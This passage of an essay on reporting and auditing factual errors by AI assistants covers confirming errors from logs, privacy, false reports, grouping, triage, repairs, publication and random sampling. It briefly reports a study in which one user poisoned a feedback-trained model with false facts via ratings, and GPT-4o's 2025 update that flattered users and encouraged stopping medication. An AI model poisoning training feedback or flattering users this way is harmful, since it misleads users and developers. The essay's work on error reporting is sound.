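The pharmacist needs much the same terms from his employer and his licensing body as a pilot gets, though these wouldn't stop the customer from suing. Hospitals already have confidential systems for such reports. These systems could pass on the question put to the assistant and its answer, with the names removed, so the pharmacist wouldn't have to trust a new organisation.

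Employees of the AI company need protection too, particularly if they know that managers have ignored an error. Confidential reporting suits most of these cases, but an employee who doesn't trust the person receiving the report may come forward only if they can stay anonymous. Just three of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey allowed anonymous reports.

Outside researchers, a smaller group, have a different worry, because sending an assistant thousands of test questions may breach the company's terms of use. Longpre and colleagues say legal protection for researchers who act in good faith is essential.

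### Confirming an error that may not happen twice

A checker has to establish that the assistant really gave the answer and that the answer was false. Asking the question again is an unreliable way to establish the first of these. If the assistant gives the wrong notice period one time in ten, a checker who asks once has a 90% chance of getting a correct answer. Asking 20 times gives an 88% chance of seeing the error at least once:

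$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If the assistant makes the mistake one time in a hundred, 20 attempts to reproduce it have only an 18% chance of success. The company may also have changed the model since the mistake occurred. Longpre and colleagues note that users of an online service often can't see which version they are using, and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce once it is fixed.

The company's log of a conversation is better evidence of an error than asking the system the same question again. FLARE-AI has an optional field for a session identifier, which lets the company find the conversation. An outside body can't search the log, so it would need a rule requiring the company to confirm or deny within, say, two weeks that its system gave the reported answer. If the company had already deleted the conversation, the report could stay on file as unconfirmed until similar reports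 arrived from unconnected people. Repeating the question would still help estimate how often the error occurs.

A trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 tested a stricter approach. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that the organisers challenged hackers to find flaws in a language model called OLMo. Longpre and colleagues add that reports had to be statistically valid and that an independent panel settled disputes. A statistical standard makes sense for a claim such as "this model often gets tenancy law wrong", but it would be too strict for a report of a single wrong dose, which can kill someone even if the assistant never repeats the error.

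The checker shows that an answer was false by comparing it with the best evidence available on the date the assistant gave it. An answer that became wrong in January counts as an error if the assistant gave it in February, but not in November. If experts disagree, the checker should leave the answer out of the error count. A panel like the one at DEF CON could decide borderline cases.

### The privacy of the logs

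Checking errors against logs requires somebody to keep the logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep records of what a system did, its standing instructions and details of the tools it used, and give them to investigators on request. Public incident databases usually lack this material because it can be sensitive. For example, the tenant might have mentioned a divorce or a debt a few lines before she asked about her notice period.

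Removing a person's name may not be enough to protect their privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. Keeping less data is safer. The company could keep a conversation longer than usual only if someone reports it, let the reporter choose which messages to include, and send the outside body a summary instead of the conversation. FLARE-AI goes further and by default stores no reports.

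Each of these protections makes an investigation harder. If the tenant leaves out an earlier message in which she mentioned living abroad, the checker won't see why the assistant chose the foreign rule. If the form's operator stores nothing, it can't notice that 40 people have reported the same error, so the recipients have to group the reports. And a company that quickly deletes conversations nobody reported can't find out how many other people received the same wrong answer. That number matters most for medical conversations, which are also the most private.

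### False and useless reports

Some reports will be wrong, a few of them deliberately. A landlord might "correct" the notice period from one month to two. A company might report every unflattering answer about its products as an error.

The danger is greatest if a developer feeds users' judgements straight into training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, using only prompts and the rating buttons, could plant false facts in a model trained on such feedback. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so routine tests might not reveal the problem. The experiments used small open models, and in one set of experiments a tenth of the training examples were malicious, a far larger share than one person could supply to a service with a billion users. But the paper cites evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share,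 so a large service is not automatically safe.

A checker should therefore confirm each correction before it influences the model. This makes checking the bottleneck, and useless reports give checkers more work. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of invalid reports on the bug bounty platform HackerOne, describes a growing number of spam and AI-written reports that make real flaws harder to find. The developer of curl made a similar complaint.

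Paying for reports of factual errors would probably attract the same kind of spam. Google doesn't pay for them. According to SecurityWeek, it told researchers that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for problems with content. Requiring a link to evidence would also help, because software can check whether the linked page exists and mentions the subject before a person reviews the report. But some users who are sure of their facts won't bother to find a link, so the system should put reports without one in a separate queue instead of rejecting them.

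### When a thousand wrong answers are one incident

If the assistant gives a thousand tenants the same wrong notice period, the reporting system should count one fault and a thousand wrong answers, so that the company knows how many faults it has to repair and how many people each one may have affected.

A workable rule would be to group wrong answers when the same assistant makes the same false claim, and to record the number of answers in each group. The system could also link groups that seem to share a cause. For example, if an assistant gives tenants the neighbouring country's rule on deposits, that claim would have its own group, but it could be linked to other false claims that may also come from a search tool that ignores the user's location.

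Software can help match new reports to existing entries in the AI Incident Database, which human editors do by hand. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. A language model ranked the incidents by how close their text was in meaning to each report's. The right incident was among the top three 98% of the time when the model had the title and description, and 77% of the time with only the title. A traditional method based on shared words reached 58%.

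Reports shorter than the median did slightly better than longer ones, which is encouraging for a system whose users will write a sentence or two.

The 98% is probably too optimistic for factual errors. News reports of one event tend to share names, places and numbers, such as the Amazon warehouse in New Jersey where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. But two people who received the same wrong notice period may describe it in different words. Reports of different errors can also look almost identical, such as "it said two months, but it's one" and "it said one month, but it's two". For factual errors, the software should therefore compare the false claim and the correct fact separately, as well as the whole text.

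Russo and colleagues also tested only reports that belonged to an incident already on file. Their software produces a ranking, so an editor still has to decide whether a report describes something new. They acknowledge that comparing texts can miss a shared cause, and they haven't tried the method in the daily running of the database. The method would work best for suggesting three likely groups to a human checker.

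Grouping reports matters because a pattern can justify action that a single report can't. Dai and colleagues compare two American systems. In one, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. This helps the individual customer. Academics have also found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from looking at the complaints together.

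Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors first noticed inflammation of the heart muscle after COVID-19 vaccination in individual patients, and later analysis of the reports helped to show that the added risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking down the reports by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner. A system for factual errors could similarly break down reports by country, language and subject. If 40 reports of wrong tenancy rules all came from one small country, the cause would be much easier to guess.

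### What to repair first

Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to classify AI incidents for triage (sorting by urgency). For factual errors, the most important factors should be how much harm the error could do, how many people receive it, and whether it is new. The invented cases below show how these factors might combine.

| Error | Harm if someone acts on it | Wrong answers a day | New? | Order |
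|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the right dose of a child's medicine | Possibly fatal | 5 | Yes | 1 |
| A foreign notice period for tenants | A month's rent | 1,000 | Yes | 2 |
| An invented court decision | A fine or a lost case | 200 | No | 3 |
| The wrong birthday for a composer | Almost none | 20,000 | No | 4 |

The harm column records the harm an error could cause rather than the harm it has caused so far. This keeps errors with delayed effects from being reviewed last, as happens in England's patient safety reviews. If an assistant states a wrong dose, the error needs attention even if the parent who reported it noticed the mistake in time.

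The number of people affected by an error is hard to judge from reports. Ten reports of a menu option that doesn't exist may represent a few hundred wrong answers, while ten reports of a slightly wrong dose may represent many thousands. The company can find out by searching its logs for similar questions, so it makes sense to search before deciding which errors to handle first.

A new kind of error deserves attention because it may be the first sign of a fault in an update. An old error that returns after a repair is almost as important, since it shows that the repair failed.

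### Correcting the answer and its cause

Google's handling of questions about liver tests shows how a correction can be too narrow. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that Google's AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so people with abnormal results might think they were healthy. Storyboard18 says Google then removed the overviews for the reported questions, but that slightly different wordings still produced them. A few hours after *The Guardian* published this, checks found that none of the reworded questions produced overviews, though users could still ask them in Google's AI Mode.

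According to TechSpot, Google left up other overviews that *The Guardian* had criticised, on cancer and mental health, saying they linked to reputable sources. Google also said that it makes "broad improvements" where overviews lack context. Outsiders can't tell from this whether it fixed the cause of an error or added to a list of blocked questions.

When an error could kill someone, the company should still block the answer first, because that takes minutes and finding the cause may take weeks. It should then look for the cause, which Ezell and colleagues say might lie in the training data, the training method, the standing instructions, the software around the model, the tools, or the information the tools return. They describe a customer-service agent that normally looks up a customer's orders but gives generic advice when the lookup service rejects its request. Correcting one piece of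 bad advice would not fix that fault.

Changing a model's standing instructions can sometimes fix a whole class of errors. In September 2024 Anthropic told its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model not to describe events after its training cutoff as unverified or rumours, and to tell the user about the cutoff date instead. Ezell and colleagues suggest that Claude had been confusing people who asked about recent news.

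The cause can also be hard to find, even for the developer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. It thought the problem might have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. Withdrawing the whole update worked without a full explanation, but this is possible only when an error begins with an update. Dai and colleagues add that the complaints succeeded partly because screenshots of flattery spread well on social media. Screenshots of a wrong notice period are unlikely to spread as well.

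The company could check whether a repair fixed the cause of an error by testing the assistant on questions that weren't used to make the repair. For example, before the repair it could write 50 rewordings of the tenant's question and find that the assistant gets 30 of them wrong. If the repaired assistant answers the reported wording correctly but still gets 28 of the 50 wrong, the repair has corrected little beyond that one answer. If it gets only two wrong, the repair has probably fixed the cause. Similar questions about deposits and rent increases would show whether the repair extends beyond notice periods.

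The person who reported the error should get a reply, since silence may put people off reporting again. The reply can be short and mostly automatic. For example, it could confirm that a checker verified the error, that 13 other people reported it, and that the company fixed it on a certain date. A company that keeps logs could also warn the other people who received the same answer, as a carmaker does when it recalls a faulty part. Such warnings would be excessive for a wrong composer's birthday but reasonable for a wrong drug dose, where they would help the people at risk more than correcting the answer for future users.

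### What to publish

A public record lets other developers check their own assistants for the same error and shows users which subjects need care. It should list grouped errors rather than individual conversations, and give the false claim, the correct fact, the assistant and version, the dates, the estimated number of answers affected and the fix for each. If the false claim is about a private person, the record should leave out the name so that it doesn't spread the claim further.

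Companies will object that such a record invites lawsuits, and some reformers do want it used that way. Dai and colleagues suggest that a reporting system could, among other uses, gather evidence for a legal case, such as one against a bank whose software rejects black applicants more often than others in the same financial position. They also note that courts treat statistics differently from individual stories. A record showing that an assistant gave 1,000 wrong answers a day for three weeks after the first confirmed report would help anyone who lost money in the third week.

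If the company didn't know about an error, a narrow safe harbour could reasonably keep the published report itself out of court. The case for protection is much weaker once the company has confirmed the error and left it in place. The record could therefore be published after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, whether or not the company has fixed the error. If the company acted quickly, the record would include that.

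Fear of lawsuits could still lead companies to confirm as few errors as possible. Outsiders can partly get round this by collecting their own data. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to let volunteers report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Dai and colleagues say the study found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm. A similar extension for AI assistants could save the user's question, the answer and the date with one click, without the company's help. It couldn't record the model's standing instructions, and its volunteers wouldn't be typical users.

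### A random audit

Even a system with all these parts can't show how many errors it misses. Finding that out requires checking a random sample of answers, whether or not anyone complained about them. Capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two collections of reports, would leave out the errors that nobody noticed, because they are in neither collection.

Suppose an assistant gives 10 million answers a day. The company draws 2,000 of them at random, checkers examine every factual statement, and they find an error in 100. The estimated error rate is 100 / 2,000, or 5%. The usual formula for the margin of error, with $p$ for the estimated rate and $n$ for the sample size, is

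$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{2000}} \approx 0.01$$

The true rate is therefore probably between about 4% and 6%. At 10 million answers a day, a 5% error rate means 500,000 wrong answers a day, with a range of 400,000 to 600,000. If the reporting system receives 250 confirmed reports about that day's answers, its capture rate is 250 / 500,000, or 0.05%, which is about one report for every 2,000 wrong answers.

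The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total of 10 million, so a service ten times as large would need no more checking. If each answer takes ten minutes to check, 2,000 answers take about 333 hours, or a week's work for eight or nine people. A company could afford to do this every week. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.2 was similar but used an AI grader. A regular audit that an outside body can check is still a proposal.

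The checkers will also make mistakes, which matter more when false answers are rare. If they wrongly marked 1% of the correct answers as false, about 19 of the 100 answers they marked as false would be correct, and the true error rate would be about 4%. Having a second person check every answer marked as false would remove most of these mistakes with little extra work.

The audit also shows which kinds of error the reports miss. In this invented breakdown, the 100 errors and 250 reports fall into four kinds:

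| Kind of error | In the sample | Estimated per day | Confirmed reports | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction that fails at once | 10 | 50,000 | 150 | 0.3% |
| An invented source | 20 | 100,000 | 60 | 0.06% |
| An outdated or foreign rule | 30 | 150,000 | 30 | 0.02% |
| A slightly wrong figure | 40 | 200,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

Failed instructions make up 60% of the reports but are the least common kind of error in the sample, so someone with only the reports would mistake them for the main problem. The estimates for each kind are rough because they rest on 10 to 40 cases, but the difference between 0.3% and 0.005% is too large to be due to chance.

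Surveys and audits are better than reports for counting factual errors this common, but they don't show how an error affected the person who received it. A checker who finds the wrong notice period in a sample doesn't know whether the tenant believed it, whether it harmed her, or whether a friend corrected her the same evening. Only the tenant can provide that information, and it affects which errors the company should fix first.

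The audit also misses rare errors. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous dose once in 100,000 answers. That is 100 people a day, yet a sample of 2,000 answers has only a 2% chance of including one. The checkers would need a sample of about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Reports can reveal such an error much sooner than audits. A weekly audit of 2,000 answers would find it about once every 50 weeks on average. With 100 dangerous answers a day, even a capture rate of 0.05% would produce a confirmed report about once every 20 days. The first report would come earlier if people notice a dangerous dose more often than the average error. But if the dose looks plausible to everyone who reads it, there may be no report until someone is hurt.

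Auditing risky subjects more heavily narrows this gap. If all the dangerous doses occur among the 5% of answers that concern health, one in 5,000 health answers contains a dangerous dose, and a sample of 2,000 health answers has a 33% chance of including one. The company can then weight the health results by health's share of all answers, so that the extra checking doesn't distort the overall error rate. The company still has to decide in advance which subjects are risky, and a report may be the first sign that a subject is.
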